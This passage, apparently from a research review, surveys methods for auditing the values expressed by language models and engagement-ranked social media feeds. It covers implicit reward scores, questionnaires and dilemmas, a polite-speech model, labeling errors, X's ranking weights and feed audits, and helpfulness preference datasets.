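Often there is no reward model to inspect, because the developer keeps it private or the training method did without one. The exponential formula offers a way around this. If reward training turned a policy π₁ into a policy π₂, rearranging the formula recovers the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/λ) × ln(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how those answers rank. An auditor who can read both policies' probabilities can therefore rank the answers by the log of the probability ratio, as if using a reward model. This works for any two policies that give some probability to the same answers, even if neither was trained from the other. In that case, the result is the reward that would turn one policy into the other.

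The raw ratio has a practical flaw, which is that it can be enormous for answers that neither policy would ever give. Christian and colleagues therefore weight it by the average of the two probabilities. Writing p for an answer's probability under π₁ and q for its probability under π₂, the mixture-weighted score is

score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

| Answer | p | q | ln q − ln p | Weighted score |
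| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sensible word | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| A junk token | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 6.9 | 0.0000035 |

By the raw ratio, the junk token looks ten times as important as the sensible word. By the weighted score it all but disappears.

To test the score, the researchers gave a small Gemma model new values. They trained it to answer questions about the best thing in the world with ten words from the dictionary's list for authority, including "obedience," "hierarchy" and "duty." On nine questions it had not seen in training, the model always answered with one of the ten words. The researchers then compared the trained model with the original and checked whether the highest-scoring words were the ones they had trained in.

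The mixture-weighted score put all ten words in its top ten. So did three of the seven other measures Christian and colleagues tried, as long as the test used the same chat format as the training. Without that format, the mixture-weighted score and one other measure did equally well. Christian and colleagues chose the mixture-weighted score because swapping the two models simply reverses its sign and the order of the words. Words on the dictionary's other lists scored zero, so the method produced no false positives for care or fairness.

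This case was easy because the researchers had trained the model to say particular words and then looked for those words. An ordinary tilt would show up faintly across many kinds of answers. The weighting also hides changes in rare answers, even when the reward behind them is large. If training raises an answer's frequency from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score will barely change, although stronger optimization could make the answer common.

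A dictionary of whole words also misses word fragments. When Christian and colleagues compared a Llama model with a Gemma model, the tokens that most distinguished Llama included "Har," "Lib" and "Un," and the one that most distinguished Gemma was a formatting mark for bold text. "Har" could begin "harmony" and "Lib" could begin "liberty," words on opposite sides of the comparison.

### Questionnaires, stances and dilemmas

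Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire for people, but researchers also use it to test language models. Each item briefly describes a person with certain goals, and respondents rate their similarity to that person on a six-point scale. Researchers average the ratings for each value and usually subtract the respondent's overall average, because some people and models agree with nearly everything.

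Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, gave models both the 40-item and the 57-item versions, with three wordings of the instructions, and averaged the results. In another variant, the models answered the 40 items in their own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave the 57-item version to X users, so an auditor could compare a model's profile with a person's. However, a chatbot's reply to "How much like you is this person?" may reflect only how it answers questionnaires.

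#### Open answers

Stance classification uses questions that are closer to ordinary conversation. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) started from prompts that people in 75 countries had written to chatbots and selected 550 that called for a judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. A model answered each prompt five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these estimates across a topic's prompts and answers gives the model's overall probability of each stance on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

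Suppose a model's answers on immigration are 30% supportive before a training stage and 45% supportive after it. Bhatia and colleagues call this 15-point change the drift magnitude. They also compute a drift time, the fraction of training completed when the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level. If that happens a tenth of the way through, the later training data contributed little to the change.

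The method measures positions on issues, not basic values. A model's support for immigration may reflect concern for refugees or a preference for economic growth, which Schwartz would put on opposite sides of his circle of values. The neutral category is just as mixed, since it can contain both refusals to answer and careful weighing of the arguments.

Han and colleagues label values directly. They collected 26,334 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots and had models answer them. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to label whether each answer expressed a given value. Almost any model's answer to a question about planning a traditional wedding will express tradition, so the share of answers that express a value is informative only when two models, or two versions of one model, answer the same messages.

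For each value, the researchers used these labels to average a model's internal activity during answers that expressed the value, then subtracted the average for answers that did not. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding that direction while the model answered the questionnaire changed its scores, which links the values it expressed in conversation to its questionnaire answers.

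They also computed directions for models instructed to prioritize the value. The two sets of directions only partly overlapped, and the part specific to instructions was associated with following instructions in general. An auditor who tells a chatbot to play someone who loves tradition is therefore measuring something other than its default values.

#### Forced choices

A model can endorse achievement and caring equally on a questionnaire, but it cannot always act on both. Dilemmas show which value it puts first when the two conflict, such as when a manager must choose between finishing a project on time and giving a grieving colleague a week off. Han and colleagues generated a set of such dilemmas. With enough of the model's choices, an auditor can fit a strength for each value using the Bradley–Terry formula, much as developers fit a reward model to raters' choices.

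It is hard to write a dilemma whose options differ only in the values they express. One option may also be more polite, more legal or more like what chatbots usually recommend. The order of the options can also affect the choice, so careful testers shuffle them.

### The polite-speech model

Cognitive scientists have studied one trade-off closely enough to write it down as an equation. A friend has baked a bad cake and asks what you think. You may want to be truthful, to make your friend feel good, and to come across as someone who is both honest and kind. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, took an existing model of how people handle such situations and fitted it to chatbots. The probability that a speaker says u when the cake deserves s stars is proportional to

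exp(α × (ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre))

U_inf measures how well the remark informs the listener, as the logarithm of the probability that a listener who hears u will guess the true rating s. U_soc measures how pleasing the remark is, as the average number of stars the listener will infer. U_pre measures self-presentation, or how clearly the remark signals the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The method estimates the three ω weights. A larger α means the speaker picks the best remark more consistently.

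The table shows a simplified case in which a cake deserves one star, leaving out self-presentation. Suppose a listener who hears "terrible" thinks the rating has an 80% chance of being one star and expects 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing", the figures are 25% and 2.5 stars, and for "amazing", they are 1% and 4.8 stars.

| Weight on informing / pleasing | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
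| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | **0.06** | −0.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.49 | **0.56** | 0.10 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.72 | **2.92** |

The bold entry in each row is the remark with the highest total utility. A speaker who cares mostly about informing says "terrible," one who cares mostly about pleasing says "amazing," and one who weights both equally says the evasive "not amazing." The fitting procedure works in reverse, inferring the weights from the remarks.

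Murthy and colleagues first ask the chatbot whether each of eight remarks would be true of each star rating, to learn how it interprets the words. They then have it choose among the remarks in many short scenes, with the options in random order, and find the weights that best explain its choices. On choices left out of the fitting, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. Halving the error shows that the method detects a real pattern in the choices, but outperforming random weights is not a stringent test.

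The researchers also checked whether instructions changed the estimated weights as expected. Telling chatbots to be informative raised the weight on informing, as it should. Telling them to make people feel good lowered that weight, but mainly raised the weight on self-presentation rather than the one on pleasing. The names given to fitted weights can mislead, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction changed how the chatbots presented themselves, or that the equation can't cleanly separate self-presentation from pleasing in chatbots.

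The method is useful for studying training because it yields a few numbers that researchers can track. Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights at regular intervals during preference optimization, for eight combinations of base model, preference data and algorithm. The method's main drawback is that it covers only short verdicts on cakes, poems and presentations, and the researchers ran into technical problems when they tried to extend it to free text. It can help detect sycophancy, but it has no term for achievement, tradition or pleasure.

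### Sensitivity to wording

A value that appears under one phrasing of a question but not another hardly counts as a value. Christian and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how stable language models' preferences are. Their own comparison of agency and communion held up across the 54 versions of the question. In their authority test, however, changing only the chat format changed which measures worked.

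Averaging over several phrasings, as Han and colleagues do, makes a score steadier but can hide how much it depends on the phrasing, so it is better to report the spread as well. If achievement moves between third and sixth place depending on the phrasing, a rise of one place after training means very little.

### Confusion between neighboring values

Most of these methods depend on a language model to name the value in a text. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested how well 21 models could do this. They assembled 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value in an older ten-value version of Schwartz's theory, and asked each model for its three best guesses. They excluded one model because it too often failed to follow the answer format. The other 20 named the right value first 68% of the time and included it among their three guesses 89% of the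 time.

About half of the errors (50.9%) confused neighboring values on the circle, roughly twice as many as the models' general labeling habits would produce. Some confusions, such as the one between stimulation and hedonism, ran in both directions, while others ran mostly in one. The models mistook universalism (concern for all people and nature) for benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) in 29.5% of cases, but mistook benevolence for universalism in only 2.9%.

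These errors do not cancel out. Taken together, the models' labels overstated openness to change by 4.91 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.00 points. If an audit finds a four-point tilt toward openness relative to a human-labeled baseline, the tilt may therefore reflect only the classifier's bias. Combining the values into Schwartz's four groups does not solve this, because more than half of the errors placed a value in the wrong group.

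The choice of classifier matters especially for hedonism and achievement. One model labeled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while another labeled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. A third labeled 41% of the achievement texts as self-direction. Two audits of the same feed could therefore differ on whether it favors hedonism just because they used different models to label the posts.

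The test was harder than a real audit in that the models had to pick one value from a list of names without definitions, whereas the feed classifier sees definitions and can give several values high scores. But it was also easier, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which two models had already agreed, which removed many ambiguous cases. Even so, two people who labeled the same text chose the same value only 62% of the time.

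### Survey answers and behavior

A questionnaire is of little use if a model's answers are unrelated to its behavior elsewhere. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested whether changing a model's survey answers also changed its other behavior. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give the lowest rating to statements about one value and their usual ratings to the rest. For comparison, they trained another version on the same statements with the ratings unchanged.

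The models then judged disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the writer refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend because doing so would endanger the writer's finances. A model that has come to care less about security should find this refusal harder to excuse. GPT-4o had marked which value each dispute involved and which verdict should become more likely. Two people checked 290 of these labels and generally found them reasonable.

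Seven values had enough disputes for a proper test. For five of them (self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism), all three models' verdicts shifted in the expected direction. Power produced a clear shift in only one model. For conformity, the survey ratings fell, but the verdicts, if anything, moved slightly the other way.

Nie and colleagues' scoring is slightly generous because it gives half credit for probability that moves to a neutral verdict. A model that only became less decisive could therefore appear to shift in the expected direction. The comparison version controls for effects of the training format, but it doesn't control for this effect if lowering a rating also makes a model less decisive.

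The experiment is good evidence that survey answers and judgments have common roots in these models, at least for most values. It doesn't show whether a model that rates achievement highly without such training also acts on it. Verdicts on Reddit disputes are also statements rather than actions. The researchers tried a text-based game in which models make a series of choices, and the clearest effect there came from lowering achievement, which the game directly rewards. Rule-following was among the values that gained in X's feed, but given the failure on conformity, a questionnaire would be a poor way to check a chatbot for the same tilt.

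### A short protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know whether preference optimization made a chatbot favor achievement. The following steps would guard against most of the errors above.

1. Name the baseline before measuring anything. Here it is the model as it stood just before preference optimization.
2. Use two methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. A questionnaire and a set of dilemmas are a weak pair if GPT-4o scores both. The mixture-weighted score needs no labeling model, so it goes well with answers to real users' messages that people have labeled by hand.
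3. Compare checkpoints from before and after training, using the same prompts, settings and labeler for each. Checkpoints in between show when the change happened. If the budget allows, train a control version on the same prompts without the preferences under study.
4. Repeat the comparison with reworded prompts, and have people check a sample of the labels for achievement and its neighbors at both checkpoints. A change no larger than the spread between wordings, or than the difference in labeling errors, does not count as a tilt.

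## Which values engagement ranking favors

Engagement records impulses as well as considered preferences. The values a feed favors therefore depend on which reactions posts provoke and how much weight the company gives each kind.

### Impulse and considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right. The host cannot tell these cases apart by watching how fast the bowl empties.

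Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 plans ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user views items one at a time. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until system 2 has had enough, and after each item it has a probability q of still wanting more. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of doing something else with the time. Each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue.

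These assumptions determine the length of an average session and its value to the user:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Here 1/(1 − q) is the number of items system 2 wants, and p/(1 − p) is the number the user views on impulse after that. In the table, v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | Items system 2 wants | Items viewed | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
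| No appeal to impulse | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Some appeal (p = 0.5) | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong appeal (p = 0.8) | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Very strong appeal (p = 0.9) | 10 | 19 | −4 |
| More satisfying, no appeal to impulse | 14 | 14 | 7 |

A platform that measures only session length could not distinguish a 14-item session worth 1 from one worth 7. As it makes its content more tempting, sessions get longer until p passes about 0.83. Beyond that point a visit does more harm than good, so system 2 stops opening the app and the platform loses the user. Advertising revenue plays no part in this. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it does damage by treating their behavior as their preference.

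The model doesn't specify what appeals to system 1. It could be something pleasant, like chips, but an insult can hold attention just as automatically. A feed that learns from automatic reactions could therefore favor pleasure or hostility, depending on which gets more reactions. It is also debatable whether system 2's preferences should always take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues say that some appeals to impulse don't harm users.

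Some evidence suggests that people's behavior partly reflects what they enjoy. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. The results suggest that people choose the first kind more readily and enjoy it more, but feel that their time was less well spent and are less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

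Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied a similar gap in how young Americans read news. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, by how much they wanted to see such posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality posts, such as those from reliable news outlets, but their reactions showed no such preference. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

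In later interviews, the 20 participants each built a news feed for an imaginary person from a set of 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement on Facebook. Randomly assembled feeds resembled the engagement ranking more closely than the participants' feeds did.

The study cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues left out four people who did not have one. The one-minute timer and the instruction to act instinctively also encouraged quick reactions, so part of the gap may come from the set-up. And people who design a feed for someone else may choose what they think others ought to read.

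### The enjoyment hypothesis

In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023) argue that social media algorithms put the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation first. Their reason is that a feed predicts one person's reactions to each post, and the company judges changes to the feed mainly by how often people open the app. Platforms also use surveys and moderation, but usually for particular problems such as clickbait.

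In Schwartz's terms, enjoyment, stimulation and personal agency correspond to hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which all belong to openness to change. This hypothesis does not include achievement, although people often mention it together with pleasure.

The hypothesis could be about the ranking objective or about the posts. An objective that counts only one user's enjoyment is individualistic whatever the posts contain. If a devout user enjoys posts about prayer, a feed that maximized her enjoyment would show her many posts that express tradition. An audit of posts can therefore test whether a feed shows more hedonism and stimulation, but not whether its objective is individualistic.

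Bernstein and colleagues made an argument but did not measure the values in a feed. They also noted a pattern that complicates their argument: Americans generally value positive emotions more than negative ones, but are more likely to share posts that express anger, disgust or fear. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that such posts may capture attention because they violate people's values. If so, engagement ranking would favor posts that offend people's values, and the values it favors would depend on what users find offensive.

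### How much a reply counts

Suppose that a friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like from a particular user and a 0.5% chance of getting a reply. A post that insults the user's political party has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. The weights X published in 2023, as listed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Counting only these two actions, the scores are

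photo = 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.12

insult = 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.29

The insult scores more than twice as high as the photo, even though the user is more than three times as likely to like the photo. The insult ranks above the photo whenever a reply counts for more than about 4.7 times as much as a like.

Replies are rare, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score, so a large weight on replies doesn't necessarily mean that the company values them highly. Social Media Today also lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. That weight would help both a friend who thanks people for their comments and an account that argues with its critics.

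X published its working weights again on August 13, 2026, as *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported on a Russian security news site. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a guide to the released code, the ranking model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has a weight of 5. X adds 15 to the reply weight if the post is original and its author and the user follow each other.

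| Weights | Holiday photo | Insult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.118 | 0.285 |
| August 2026, most posts (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| August 2026, original posts by mutual follows (like 0.5, reply 20) | 0.150 | 0.415 |

The insult scores higher than the photo in every row. But the change can reverse the order when the photo comes from a mutual follow and the insult from a stranger. The photo then scores 0.150, while the insult's score drops from 0.115 to 0.086 because X multiplies it by 0.75 when the user does not follow its author.

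This could explain Nikita Bier's claim that ragebait fell when X gave more weight to replies to friends' posts. X made that change after Epstein and colleagues had collected their data. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. Bier described the change as a fifteenfold boost, but the released code adds 15 to a base of 5, which makes the reply weight four times as large. Under these weights, an insulting post by a mutual follow would gain more than the photo.

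Other signals can matter more than replies. The August code adds 0.004 for each second that X expects the user to spend on a post. If X doesn't rescale its predictions first, ten more expected seconds on the photo would add 0.04, enough to close the gap with the insult in the middle row. Viewing time is also the kind of signal that Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to warn about. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute about the 2023 formula, Narayanan approved that it apparently didn't predict whether users would pause on a tweet, because he thought counting pauses would amplify trashy posts that people can't help looking at.

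The "not interested" button counts against a post. Mick, an X user who follows the code releases, gives its weight as −43.2 in August and −55.72 in December (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, 2026). At the August weight, the insult in the middle row would lose its lead over the photo if it were only about 0.1 percentage points more likely to get a "not interested." Mick also found a label for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count toward the feed rank of a post with this label. Mick could not confirm that X had switched this on, because the last step is missing from the public code.

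Determining which values X's feed favored in 2023 or favors now therefore requires data on the posts in actual feeds, not just the reply weight.

### The values in X's feed

Epstein and colleagues collected such data in autumn 2024. They measured amplification only among posts by accounts the users followed, so strangers' posts could not distort the result. A language model scored the posts for Schwartz's values, and the researchers then estimated how each group of values was related to a post's chance of amplification.

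| Group of values | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Conservation | 0.133 |
| Openness to change | 0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 |

A positive coefficient means X was more likely to amplify posts expressing those values. The feed amplified openness to change, as the enjoyment hypothesis predicts, but the coefficient for conservation was about four times as large. The feed demoted self-enhancement, the group that includes achievement. This is evidence against the popular claim that engagement favors achievement, at least on X at that time.

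Epstein and colleagues also compared broader groups of values. The coefficient was 0.023 for individualist values, which combine openness to change with self-enhancement, and 0.002 for collectivist values, which combine conservation with self-transcendence. This comparison is misleading as support for the enjoyment hypothesis because the collectivist figure combines a gain for conservation with a loss for self-transcendence.

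Among single values, rule conformity (0.023), societal security (0.021) and tradition (0.017) were among the most amplified. Caring (−0.012), dependability (−0.009), universal concern (−0.006) and the preservation of nature (−0.003) were reduced. Posts that express one value often express others too, so the researchers reduced the 19 values to four statistical components, which captured about 90% of the variation, and then worked back to the single values. Values that tend to appear together will therefore get similar estimates, which makes these figures less certain than they look. An estimate for hedonism alone would depend heavily on which other values appear with it in posts. The group results do not settle its direction either, because hedonism sits between a group that was amplified and a group that was reduced.

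Conservation values are related to political conservatism but distinct from it. A progressive who demands that a politician stand trial is appealing to rules, and so is a conservative who complains about illegal immigration. Much political anger concerns broken rules and threats to society, so engagement ranking may have amplified conservation values by amplifying angry posts. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit with other evidence about anger on the platform.

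#### Users' own values

The accounts people followed broadly matched their values. A user's values had an average rank correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from those accounts, but a correlation of −0.150 with the values that X amplified.

Amplification is relative to the posts available, so the negative figure does not mean that the whole feed opposed its users' values. Suppose 30% of the available posts express caring and 10% express tradition, and the ranked feed changes these shares to 27% and 12%. The feed has demoted caring and amplified tradition, but it still shows more than twice as many posts expressing caring. A user who values caring most would be served worse than before, but most of the posts she sees would not be ones she objects to.

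The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans. The table also shows how closely people's values matched those in the posts they liked, reposted or replied to, and how much they believed the feed amplified their own values.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
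| Values they thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |

Both samples show a clear mismatch between the feed and Democrats' values. For Republicans, the correlation was slightly negative in the main study and slightly positive in the replication, so it was probably close to zero. Both groups thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

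People in the study mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, and only replies departed from this pattern. Stanford HAI's article about the study states that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts contradict this.

This fits the loop that Epstein and colleagues suspect, in which angry replies bring Democrats more posts to argue with, but the evidence is weak. The data on users' own engagement contain 961 labeled actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65, too few to measure a correlation for each party with much confidence.

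Replies also cannot explain the whole mismatch. Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all matched their values at least slightly, but amplification did not. Something besides each user's own engagement must have influenced the ranking, possibly the behavior of other users. Epstein and colleagues found that the total likes, reposts and replies on a post were less closely related to users' values than users' own likes and reposts were, and that these totals fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model that learns from all users could reproduce this pattern in everyone's feed.

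### Anger and stated preferences

Milli and colleagues asked participants to rate the emotions and politics in each post and how it made them feel, but did not score posts for basic values. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
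| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, from the author's side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

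Readers felt slightly happier with the ranked posts, which gives the enjoyment hypothesis a little support. But they also felt sadder, more anxious and angrier, and the increase in anger was more than twice as large as the increase in happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked timeline to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that people return to a platform that makes them feel good.

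The last two rows concern whether users wanted these posts. People rated the ranked posts slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, but for political posts they preferred the chronological timeline. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so the mismatch between what people did and what they said they preferred was clearest for political posts.

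#### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they scored the roughly 20 posts that person had rated, giving 1 for "yes," 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no," and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. These posts expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those in the engagement timeline. Readers' feelings changed in the same directions. If engagement ranking already maximized enjoyment, there should have been less room for this improvement.

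The selection was also less partisan and less hostile, because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same, so people seem to object to hostility mainly when they are its target.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that the news feeds their participants built exposed readers to about as much political variety as the engagement ranking did. These participants were designing a feed for an imaginary person and often named diversity as a goal, whereas Milli and colleagues asked people what they themselves wanted to see. The wording of the question may matter as much as the choice between stated and revealed preferences.

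The simulation had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected around half of them. A platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts by political opponents that few people in the study had a chance to rate. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of less hostile posts. This greatly reduced hostility toward opponents without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

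### Accounts that never reply

An audit with automated accounts helps test the reply explanation, because these accounts never replied to anyone. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes 1,120 accounts that browsed X from November 5 to 28, 2024. GPT-4o controlled the accounts, playing 14 invented people with different backgrounds and political views. It could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

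| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% |

Amplification here is a relative change, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. X amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts, with no significant change for right-leaning accounts.

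The accounts never replied, so their own replies cannot have caused this. They may still have sent a similar signal by opening the replies to provocative posts. Social Media Today lists a weight of 10 for opening a conversation and staying for at least two minutes, nearly as much as for a reply. X's model may also have learned from similar users who did reply. The audit therefore counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which each user's own replies train the feed to show that user provocative posts, but a loop across many users remains possible.

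The political results also suggest that personalization was not the main cause. X amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for left-leaning accounts (22.3%) and right-leaning accounts (24.5%). It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts, and it showed right-leaning accounts 17.0% fewer of them. If X had learned only from each account's behavior, left-leaning accounts should have received more left-leaning posts.

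The accounts were new, so X had little history to learn from. They chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so X also partly shaped their chronological feeds. The researchers told the model to act at least once every five posts, which may have made the accounts more active than many real users. Political leaning and toxicity are also only rough guides to basic values, because a toxic post can express dominance, tradition or universal concern, depending on whom it attacks and why.

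### Engagement and the company's other choices

The audit with automated accounts measures the combined effect of ranking posts and adding posts from strangers. The combined effect is the right measure of what users see when they switch feeds, but it can't show whether the ranking of a given set of posts is skewed.

Even a tilt among posts from followed accounts, such as the one Epstein and colleagues found, need not come from engagement. The August 2026 code contains many rules that do not predict any behavior. As described in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X

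- multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts by followed accounts
- reduces each further post by the same author, to 62.5% of its score for the second post and 43.75% for the third
- lifts one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth place
- replaces some high-scoring posts that are too similar to others
- reorders posts so that ads appear next to suitable content.

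X also decides separately whether to show a post at all, and it applies stricter checks to posts by strangers.

None of these rules mentions caring or tradition, but they can still affect the balance between values. For example, Epstein and colleagues found that people tend to repost what fits their own values. If a user's friends share those values, a 25% reduction for reposts would make the feed favor those values less, even if X predicted engagement perfectly. The code describes the system almost two years after 2024, so X may not have used this rule then.

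The same uncertainty applies to the amplification of right-leaning posts. These posts would increase equally for users on both political sides if the model had learned from a user base whose engagement favors them, as Epstein and colleagues' totals suggest, or if the company had deliberately promoted them. Outside audits cannot distinguish these explanations. X could do so by changing one weight at a time for randomly chosen users and scoring the values in their feeds.

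Companies also mix engagement with other goals. Bernstein and colleagues give two examples from Facebook. A change meant to promote conversations between friends ended up spreading more misinformation. The company also tried ranking posts lower if users considered them "bad for the world," but dropped the change because people used Facebook less. In the second case, the company had chosen a value on purpose, but engagement still determined whether it kept that value.

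The timing of the studies also limits them. Epstein and colleagues collected their posts in the last weeks of an American presidential campaign, and the automated accounts started browsing on election day. People argue unusually often about crime, borders and the conduct of elections then, which could make rule-following and societal security more engaging than they normally are. Milli and colleagues worked in February 2023, outside an election season, and still found a clear increase in anger, so that increase, at least, does not depend on a campaign.

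Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one understates how much engagement ranking has changed what people see. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors learn to write posts that rank well, so over the years the chronological feed will have taken on some of the same tilt.

### News, short video and music

The findings about Twitter may not apply to platforms where people engage in other ways. According to 2021 reporting that Milli and colleagues cite, TikTok's algorithm predicted how long a person would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. A person can watch a video to the end out of pleasure, curiosity or disgust, and the viewing time will be about the same. Replies probably matter less on TikTok than they did on Twitter in 2023, so a bias that depends on people arguing in replies should be weaker.

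Music offers even less opportunity for confrontation, because a listener who dislikes a song will usually skip it. Engagement would then be a better measure of enjoyment, and the enjoyment hypothesis would be more likely to be right. This prediction is based on how people use these services, and testing it would require scoring songs or videos for values, as Epstein and colleagues did with posts.

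Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that readers' quick reactions to news can fail to favor reliable articles, even when those readers want reliability. But reliability is not one of Schwartz's values. An unreliable article may appeal to fear for the nation's security, sympathy for victims or pleasure at an opponent's embarrassment, so a ranking that favors unreliable articles could tilt toward any of these.

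## Which values helpfulness ratings favor

Developers of a feed have to infer what people want from what they do, while chatbot developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. A considered choice should be a better guide than an angry reply. But the result still depends on what the raters think they are judging, who they are, which answers they see and how developers combine their votes, and each of these can introduce a value judgment.

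### From instruction to reward

For its public dataset HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic told crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. A rater who looks for support will choose caring answers more often than one who looks for information, yet the dataset records their votes as answers to the same question. Asking each rater twice would not expose the problem, because people can apply their own reading of the word consistently.

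The raters and the answers also vary from one dataset to the next:

| Dataset | Who rates | What they compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | Two answers to a request |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | Two answers, usually from different models |
| PRISM | Crowdworkers from many countries, often discussing values or controversies | Up to four answers, drawn from 21 models |
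| Community Alignment | People in five countries | Four answers that one model wrote to reflect diverse values |

Raters can only express preferences about ways the answers differ. If both answers to a question about marriage are secular, raters can't favor tradition. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that this limit matters in practice. Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to hold conversations about values. But PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice.

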